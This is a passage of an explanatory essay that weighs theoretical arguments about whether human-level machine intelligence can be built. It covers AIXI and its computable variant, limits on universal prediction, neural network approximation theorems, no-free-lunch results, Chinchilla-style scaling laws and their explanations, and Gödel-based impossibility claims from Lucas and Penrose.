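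Hutter did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Another agent could still do far better in our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which nobody would want to ride in because it would start without knowing anything about roads. Hutter makes a similar point about robots, which may work perfectly until the battery goes flat, when it is too late to learn about charging.

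AIXI also has trouble reasoning about other agents like itself. It considers only worlds that a computer could produce, and no computer could produce AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXI agents meet, each therefore faces a world it doesn't consider. For the same reason, AIXI can't represent itself as part of its surroundings. This is an odd limitation for an ideal of intelligence, since people reason about one another all the time.

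### What a computable version would cost

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, which he outlined in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He calls it AIXItl, after its limits on computing time (t) and program length (l).

The machine first checks every possible proof up to some maximum length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that these proofs show never overestimate the reward they will get. On every turn, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and the machine takes the action with the highest estimate.

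There are roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each turn takes about 2^l × t steps. If l is 100, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and t is 1,000, one turn takes about 1.3 × 10³³ steps. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose a single action. If l is 10 megabytes, which is small for a modern program, 2^l has 24 million digits. Checking the proofs would normally take even longer.

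In theory, this fills part of the gap that the argument from physics left. Hutter argues that if a program of a given length and speed can outperform people, AIXItl will too, with a slowdown he admits is "unfortunately very large". He concludes that he has reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". This is a real result, but those questions include nearly everything an engineer would want to know.

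Engineers eventually found fast alternatives to the impractically slow decoder in Shannon's proof, but nobody has found a fast equivalent of AIXI. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a drastically simplified version that learned to play noughts and crosses and a reduced form of Pac-Man. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the AIXI framework the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but says it has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

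### An arbitrary choice

The choice of reference machine matters far more for an agent than for a predictor. Suppose that on another machine world C takes 1 bit instead of 4, while A and B still take 2 and 3 bits. C now has 4/7 of the weight, A has 2/7 and B has 1/7. Trying the right lever is worth (2n − 1)/7, which is less than n/2 however many rounds remain, so AIXI will always pull the left lever. It will never correct this, because all three worlds look the same to an agent that only pulls left. If the real world is B, AIXI will earn half of what it could.

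In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a general version of this. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, there is a reference machine that gives about half the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward after the first disobedience. AIXI will then follow the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. For example, if the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI would do worse than random guessing.

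The same trick works on the scale of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed. An agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent could if the machine is chosen suitably. Leike and Hutter also showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent there is some world that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. One of Hutter's main theorems about AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other agent.

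Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles which machines to use instead. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and an ordinary one doesn't help much, because a machine that makes AIXI obey a rule whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs a translator of only 10 bits to run ordinary programs. Someone would also have to decide which machine counts as ordinary.

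Extra exploration removes the dependence on the machine in the long run. But under the known method, the agent takes actions that it rates as very likely to be disastrous. An agent can even meet the formal standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since it then does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

AIXI is elegant, but no computer can run it. An elegant theory of a machine that computers can run may not exist, because Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that even a theory of prediction for such machines can't be both simple and very powerful.

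For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each prediction. That program is barely longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

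Legg also proved that beyond some value of n, which he put at around 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then run the predictor. That program would itself have this power, but describing it would take only the rules of proof and the number n, which is far fewer than n bits. This contradicts the first result, so no such proof exists. Legg concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

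This probably explains less about why AI has so little theory than it seems to. People don't have the predictive power that Legg describes either. Encryption programs are short, and nobody can learn to predict their output by watching it, so a machine could match a person and still fall far below his threshold. The sequences that cause the trouble are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, though that predictor is itself impossibly slow. A useful theory would have to limit the time available to both the predictor and the program generating the sequence, which he thought would be much harder to analyse.

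### Representing a function and learning it

Modern AI uses neural networks, which have their own theorems. A network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple curves. In 1989, George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a large enough network with just one layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes.

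The reason is easy to see for one input. A steep rising curve added to one that falls a little later makes a narrow bump. Enough bumps of different heights, placed side by side, can approximate any smooth curve, much as the bars in a bar chart do. A hundred bumps might be enough for one input, but the same resolution for ten inputs would take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, bumps. Trained networks often manage with far fewer units, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

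Most of today's language models use a design called the transformer, which reads text and predicts what comes next. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, but it can write down intermediate results and read them again, much as Turing's machine uses its tape. In 2019, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it can store numbers with unlimited precision. Later proofs require less precision, but the memory must still grow with the problem. If some program can match a person, these theorems imply that a large enough transformer with the right weights can too.

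Training can fail to find those weights. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp, which lights when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. A small network can represent this rule exactly, but a guess at the group that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp no better than chance. Networks learn by making small changes that reduce their errors, and here almost no small change helps. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of training fails on such problems once there are more than a few dozen switches. Someone who knew the form of the rule could use algebra to find the secret group from little more than 100 examples.

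Landgrebe and Smith make the same distinction. They accept that what networks can represent is not the bottleneck, but correctly point out that the 1989 theorem doesn't show that training will find the right function. They also object that the theorem needs a fixed function, whereas human situations keep changing. This is less convincing, because the input can include everything a person has experienced so far, and a finite life contains only a finite amount of experience.

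*From AGI to ASI* connects these results to AIXI. A model trained on enough varied text becomes an increasingly universal predictor, and developers can add planning to it, as Hutter added actions to Solomonoff's method. The paper sees this as some support for the conjecture that current methods can go quite far, if the models can represent enough and the training is powerful enough. The theorems largely justify the first condition, but justifying the second would require a theory of how networks learn.

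### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that in one sense no single learning method can work well on everything.

Suppose all 32 sequences of five bits are equally likely, and the first four bits are 1111. Two sequences start this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. A rule that predicts another 1 will be right half the time, and so will a rule that predicts a 0. The same holds for any other first four bits, so every method does equally well on unseen cases when its results are averaged equally over all possible worlds.

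The theorem assumes that all possible worlds are equally likely, which hardly anybody believes. Most long sequences are random noise from which nothing can be learned, yet people learn a good deal. Solomonoff's method avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving simple worlds more weight. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out human-level machine intelligence, but it does mean that any theory of a successful learner needs a premise about what the world is like, which mathematics alone can't supply.

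Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further, arguing that "this system is an AGI" has no meaning until one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. His main proof takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system counts as general if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does.

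This is true but not very surprising, since nobody calls a system general because it can do one task. A second theorem is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If an AGI may fail 5% of the time, Majumdar has to move more than 5% of the weight to a task the AGI can't do.

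Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error. That seems too strong, because a forecaster can specify the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues did so when they gave ten abilities equal weight, and "the full range of intellectual work people do" at least indicates where the tasks come from. Majumdar's more useful point is that a theory has to specify the tasks and their weights before it can derive anything. He notes that people aren't general in an absolute sense either, since they are very bad at large-scale arithmetic.

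### Three claims about what is enough

Others have proposed short statements of what it would take to produce intelligence, without claiming to derive them.

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Their starting conjecture was that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that much of what skilled people do doesn't consist of following rules that anyone could write down. He was largely right about the programs of his time. His objection matters less now because neural networks can be trained to recognise faces without anyone first describing precisely how to do it.

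In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger structures and changes them according to rules. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis, like the germ theory of disease. Their evidence came from programs that solved puzzles and from people who described their thoughts while solving similar ones.

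Critics such as Stevan Harnad replied that symbols defined only by other symbols don't refer to anything, so the system can't know what it is talking about. A simpler problem, for the question of what machines can do, is that Newell and Simon's claim leaves open how to find an intelligent program. They meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent. Since their symbol systems are universal computers, this is close to claiming that the right program exists.

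*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, suggested that intelligence could develop from an agent's efforts to maximise reward in a rich environment. To be good at getting nuts, a squirrel needs to see them, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. A powerful enough learner with a simple goal might acquire such abilities without anyone designing each one. The best evidence came from programs that had taught themselves to play Go and chess at superhuman level, although games have exact scores and a computer can play millions of them quickly.

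Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single number can't properly represent several conflicting goals. This objection matters a great deal for safety, but the hypothesis has a more basic weakness as an argument that AGI is achievable. Silver and his colleagues didn't guarantee how much experience the agent would need. Evolution also fits their description, and it took billions of years to produce human intelligence.

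### What a general agent must contain

Some recent theorems apply to agents that computers could run. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must contain a model of its environment. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can see everything relevant.

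The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a lever pays out with some unknown probability. The agent chooses between "at most 30 payouts in 100 pulls" and "more than 30", and then makes the same choice with other numbers in place of 30. A competent agent will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so the number at which it switches is roughly how many times the lever pays out in 100 pulls. The extracted model is more accurate when the agent makes fewer mistakes and can handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to settings with hidden information and randomness.

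This contradicts the idea that an agent could become general through reflexes alone, but it starts with a general agent and works out what must be inside it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, also looks for necessary conditions and lists 23, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. Unlike most writers on the subject, he makes five predictions that could prove him wrong. Even if all 23 are necessary, meeting them might not be enough.

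### Applying the five tests

| Candidate | First test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's method | 3. Sufficient conditions | It requires a calculation that no machine can complete |
| AIXI | 1. A target it can derive | Where people fall on its scale depends on the reference machine |
| AIXItl | 1. A target it can derive | It rates programs on the same scale |
| Theorems on what networks can represent | 3. Sufficient conditions | Training may not find the right weights |
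| Dartmouth conjecture | 1. A target it can derive | "Every feature of intelligence" has no definition to derive anything from |
| Physical symbol system hypothesis | 2. Tested premises | The evidence came mostly from puzzles and similar problems |
| *Reward is enough* | 3. Sufficient conditions | Nobody can tell in advance whether a learner is "powerful enough" |
| World-model theorems | 3. Sufficient conditions | They give only necessary ones |

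AIXItl comes closest. If everyone agreed on a reference machine, it would have the clear target of doing at least as well as any program within its limits. It would still depend on the untested premise that some program as capable as a person has a proof that it never overestimates its own reward. A program that always predicts zero reward would qualify, but AIXItl would have no reason to choose it. An emulated human brain might do excellent work, but nobody knows how to prove anything useful about how much reward it would earn. Even if someone found such a proof, the search would still take 2^l × t steps for every action.

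## Are scaling laws a theory, or an extrapolation?

The theorems about what neural networks can represent don't show that training will find the right weights. AI companies have relied heavily on scaling laws to decide what to train. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made these laws famous. It reported that a language model's error falls as a power of each of the three quantities, so every tenfold increase in one of them reduces the error by about the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range.

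### The formula

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have an error of about 2.3, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would have an error of zero.

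The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model can eliminate, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite network and finite data.

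Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected the fitted constants. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and to one with ten times as many of each.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
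| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra error from finite size | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Extra error from finite data | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted error | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The larger model needs about a hundred times as much computation, since computation is roughly proportional to N × D. The part of the error above the floor falls by more than half, but the total error falls by only 4%. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and an infinitely large model would reach only 16.2%.

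Both columns are extrapolations, because the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

### Two corrections

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the length of the run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

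The new advice implied that the largest models of the time were too big for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this prediction, which could have failed, by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were less reliable than their advice to increase model size and data equally. They reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, establishing it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too soon because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing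 Vector Figures* (2026) has since recovered the data from the published graph and found a range more than forty times as wide, though its results still support the advice.

Extrapolations depend on which constants are used. With the original ones, the larger model in the table would reach an error of 1.806, but with the corrected ones, no model of any size can get below 1.817. The uncertainty in that floor is about 0.03, so researchers can't say precisely how much room for improvement remains, even on the narrow task of predicting text.

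### What the formula leaves out

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla recipe closely. Its rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The formula still covers such models, since N and D can take any values.

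The scaling law has no term for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such training can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

The formula also has no term for computation used when the model answers a question. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, even though the model's error in predicting text hasn't changed.

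Researchers have started to fit curves for these methods too. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, introduced in September 2024, showed scores on a mathematics exam rising roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published experiments on reinforcement learning that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their curves were S-shaped and levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the training method. These curves track success at tasks, which is closer to what people want to know, but they too are fitted to results, not derived from a theory.

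### Why would error follow a power law?

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric explanation of scaling laws. Suppose d numbers capture everything about a text that helps predict the next token. Each text is then a point in a d-dimensional space, called the data manifold. A network with N parameters divides this space into about N cells and makes a straight-line approximation in each.

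The width of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the cell's width, and the error depends on the square of that miss. The error above the floor should therefore be proportional to

N^(−4/d)

This would also explain why the trend lasts so long. If d is 53, halving the width of the cells takes 2⁵³ (about nine million billion) times as many parameters, so builders would run out of money long before their models had learned all the detail.

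To test the idea, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained network, and found exponents close to 4/d. The formula fit language models less well. Kaplan's team had found an exponent of 0.076, which implies a d of about 53, but the measured value was at least 90, which would give an exponent of at most 0.044.

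Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for this by predicting an exponent of *at least* about 4/d, since data with a simple structure should be easier to learn. That rescues the theory but makes it a poor guide to how fast language models will improve. There is also some doubt about which exponent it should predict. Kaplan's formula had no floor. Hoffmann's has one and gives an exponent of about 0.35 for model size, which would imply a d of about 11.

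Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the account to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). More examples also cover the space more finely, so its dimension should govern the data exponent too, provided that the network is large enough not to limit performance. If the network's size stays fixed as data grows, the error approaches a limit set by that size. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the fixed-size case less relevant to AI progress because developers have kept increasing both network size and data. It also says that the causes of scaling laws remain poorly understood.

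*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from skills instead of geometry. It assumes that predicting text requires a great many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, that a network either has or lacks each one, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. If the skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the error remaining after a network has learned n skills is proportional to n^(−α). If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the error of a network with N parameters falls as N^(−α).

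One experiment trained neural networks on an artificial task made up of 500 puzzles, each of which asked whether an odd number of three particular bits were on. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but their average error over all 500 fell along a smooth power law.

The evidence from real language is thin. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same skill, and measured how quickly the clusters shrank from the most common to the rarest. The slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. That fits the theory's prediction of −1.08, but it would also fit any α from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's exponent and Hoffmann's. They acknowledge that most tokens become gradually easier to predict, which may mean that skills don't come in separate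 pieces. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time.

The most impressive derivation is more recent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two measured properties of a collection of text:

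- β describes how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. At distance n, its strength is proportional to n^(−β).
- γ describes how much earlier text helps. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).

In a sample of P tokens, random noise is proportional to P^(−1/2), and a model can learn only from connections stronger than that. The longest context it can use is therefore proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Putting this length into the rule for γ gives an error above the floor proportional to

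P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of short children's stories, the measured values of β and γ were 0.88 and 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and cut the error above the floor by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When models were trained on growing samples of each collection, the error fell at close to the predicted rates, and the predictions had no free constants that could be adjusted to fit the results.

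Sharma and Kaplan wanted this kind of success for language and didn't get it. But the result covers only cases in which data is the bottleneck, and the test used small models with a few tens of tokens of context. Today's largest models can use more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use its available context well. The experiments support this assumption for the networks tested, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for some simpler kinds of network.

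### From error to ability

All these derivations predict error on text. To conclude from them that human-level intelligence can be built, someone would also have to show what a machine with a given error can do.

Matching people's error at predicting the next token is evidently not enough to make a model as intelligent as a person. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people compete with language models at this task, and the people did worse than even fairly small models that nobody would call intelligent.

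A better argument concerns a model at the floor, one that predicts text perfectly. It would continue a physicist's half-finished proof as a physicist would, and finish an accountant's report as an accountant would. It would therefore do at least the written part of intellectual work as well as the people who wrote its training data. That seems right, but under the formula a model reaches the floor only with infinite size and data, so the question is how capable a model would be slightly above it.

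A model whose average error is slightly above the floor could still lack an ability that people care about. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a decisive step in someone's reasoning, and that the model gives the right step a probability of 1% where an expert reader would give it 50%. This would ruin most long arguments, yet it adds only 0.001 × ln 50, or about 0.004, to the average error. The floor is uncertain by several times that much. A model could also acquire such an ability with hardly any change in its error.

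Researchers have tried to measure the connection instead of deriving it. Before finishing GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI predicted its final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were accurate, but OpenAI said some other abilities remained hard to predict.

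Later studies support that caution. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that error is highly predictable, but that the record for particular abilities is much less conclusive. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. A task that fits a straight line poorly may still be predictable, but a forecaster needs to know in advance which kind of curve to expect.

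Some of the irregularity comes from how people score the tasks. If a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per digit, it succeeds 35% of the time, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. In a multiple-choice test, a model can give the correct answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong, because its probability for a wrong answer has risen more.

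Better scoring doesn't remove all the surprises. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which larger models do worse. For example, when asked to repeat a well-known saying with a word changed, larger models were more likely to give the familiar version. The paper also lists tasks on which performance first falls and then recovers as models get larger.

The same review cites a more encouraging 2025 study, in which Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same error, even if they differ in size and design. So lower error is a good sign of greater ability when developers scale up a model without changing its data. But developers often change their data, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with equal computation on different data can perform differently on the same tasks.

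Michaud's model of skills comes closest to supplying the missing step. In it, a network learns a skill once the training data contains enough examples that need it. A skill that helps with one token in a billion therefore takes a thousand times as much text to learn as one that helps with one token in a million. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast new abilities by estimating how often each skill is needed. But nobody has a list of the skills that make up human-level intelligence, let alone their frequencies. Some of the most important, such as having an idea that no one has written down, may hardly appear in the data.

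### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that would cover much more than scaling laws. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how things move, and in April 2026 they set out five lines of evidence for it.

Some simplified networks have exact solutions, which show, for example, that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Other networks are easier to analyse when treated as infinitely wide. Simple laws, including the scaling laws, describe certain averages. Another such law concerns sharpness, which is how sharply the error curves around the network's current weights. In one common form of training with step size η, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists have also learned how to adjust some training settings as networks grow, so engineers can choose them on a small model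 and reuse them on a large one. Networks that differ in design or training data often end up representing the world in similar ways, which suggests a common cause.

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It should give a single account of the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights. They also want it to be simple and useful to engineers, with clearly stated limits on where it applies.

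They acknowledge that this is far off, writing that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They say they "still do not know" why error follows a power law or what sets the exponent, although they cite the work of Cagnetta's team as progress.

Some people say that a theory of deep learning would have turned up by now. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that many more people are working on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Others doubt that anyone could ever understand something as complicated as a large language model from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful, as the rules for training settings show. These are reasonable answers to the claim that a theory of deep learning is impossible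 or pointless.

It is unclear whether learning mechanics would bear on human-level intelligence. Its proponents compare the study of neural networks to physics, biology and psychology, with learning mechanics corresponding to physics. A model's capabilities correspond to psychology, which they describe as the level farthest from their theory. None of their ten open problems concerns human-level ability.

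A good theory of training could still help indirectly, by showing which abilities training can produce. For example, it might include a proof that a certain kind of network will learn a certain kind of reasoning from a given amount of data. Someone would then have to show that this reasoning, together with whatever else the network had learned, was enough for the full range of intellectual work.

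### Moore or Kepler

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, rather than universal laws like gravity. That description is hard to dispute, because the constants come from fitting curves and change with the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their trend at the largest scales.

The usual reply is that science often starts this way. Simon and colleagues mention Johannes Kepler, who worked out the laws of planetary motion from observations in the early 1600s, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. Kepler's laws were useful in the meantime. He used them to predict that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun in November 1631, and the astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched it happen.

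The comparison with Kepler's laws is a fair defence of using scaling laws to plan training runs, but a weaker defence of using them to forecast AGI. Astronomers wanted to know where the planets would be, and Kepler's laws predicted that. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which people care about mainly because lower loss tends to go along with greater ability.

Newton's theory also implied that a cannonball fired horizontally from a high enough mountain, at about eight kilometres per second, would never come down. Newton had derived the possibility of an artificial satellite 270 years before anyone launched one. Kepler's laws could not show this, because they described bodies already in orbit and not how to put a new one there. Scaling laws are similarly limited. They describe how known training methods behave, and nobody has yet derived from them what it would take to build a machine that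 matches a person.

The five tests give different results depending on what one wants the laws to show.

| Test | Low error on text | Human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A target it can derive | Yes | No, because nobody knows which error would be low enough |
| 2. Tested premises | Largely, for the fitted formula; only partly for its explanations | The link between error and ability is measured task by task |
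| 3. Sufficient conditions | Roughly, if the data and training method stay similar | None |
| 4. Measurable quantities | Parameters, tokens and computation | The same quantities, but with no known amounts |
| 5. What would refute it | A large model whose error is well above the curve | Nothing specific |

Scaling laws are a well-tested extrapolation for error on text, with the beginnings of a theory behind it. They fail the first test for human-level intelligence, because they don't predict whether a model will reach it. If a company trained the larger model in the example and measured an error of exactly 1.886, the scaling law's prediction would be correct even if the model still couldn't do an accountant's job.

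## Has anyone proved that it cannot be done?

Scaling laws don't establish whether any model will match a person. A proof that no machine can would settle the question, and several people claim to have such a proof or something close to it. Their arguments use logic, the theory of hard computing problems, the mathematics of unpredictable systems, and the physical limits of chips.

A proof that human-level machine intelligence cannot be built would have to rule out every possible method, as Church and Turing's proofs did for Hilbert's decision problem. Unlike Church and Turing, anyone who offered such a proof would also have to explain why machines can't do what brains, which are physical objects, already do.

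### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A computer can start from a fixed list of axioms and print everything that follows from them by fixed rules. The theorem applies to any such system F that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, which makes G true.

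The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. In his argument, the mathematics that any machine proposed as a match for his mind can produce corresponds to some formal system F. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but the machine can't prove G, so it doesn't match his mind. Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

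Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. He might know this for a simple system, but an F that matched a human mind would contain everything a person could ever work out, and people can't establish that all their own reasoning is consistent. Even experts can be wrong about whether a short list of axioms is consistent. In 1902 Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, was about to publish the second volume of his main work when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that its axioms led to a contradiction.

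People also have limits like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. This does not make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Likewise, a second machine with the extra axiom that F is consistent can prove G, but it will have an unprovable statement of its own.

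Penrose's 1994 version tries to avoid the problem. Suppose that mathematicians know their methods are sound and know that these methods amount to some system F. They could then conclude that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so their methods would go beyond F, which contradicts the assumption that they amount to F. Penrose therefore gives up the assumption that the methods amount to a system. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the other assumption, that we know our methods are sound, leads to a contradiction by itself. That assumption is also much easier to give up, since mathematicians make mistakes.

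If Penrose is right, brains must do something that no computer can imitate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, where gravity affects quantum states in a way that no established theory describes. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a warm brain would destroy such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too quickly to affect a neuron. Hameroff and others dispute his figures. But even if the effect is real, engineers might build a device that uses it, so the argument would rule out human-level intelligence in computers but not in all machines.

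### Learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a newer argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking is a kind of computation and that a computer could in principle have human-level intelligence. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce such a computer by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast as situations become more complex.

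They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and describing a situation takes up to n bits. She wants a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, whose behaviour satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

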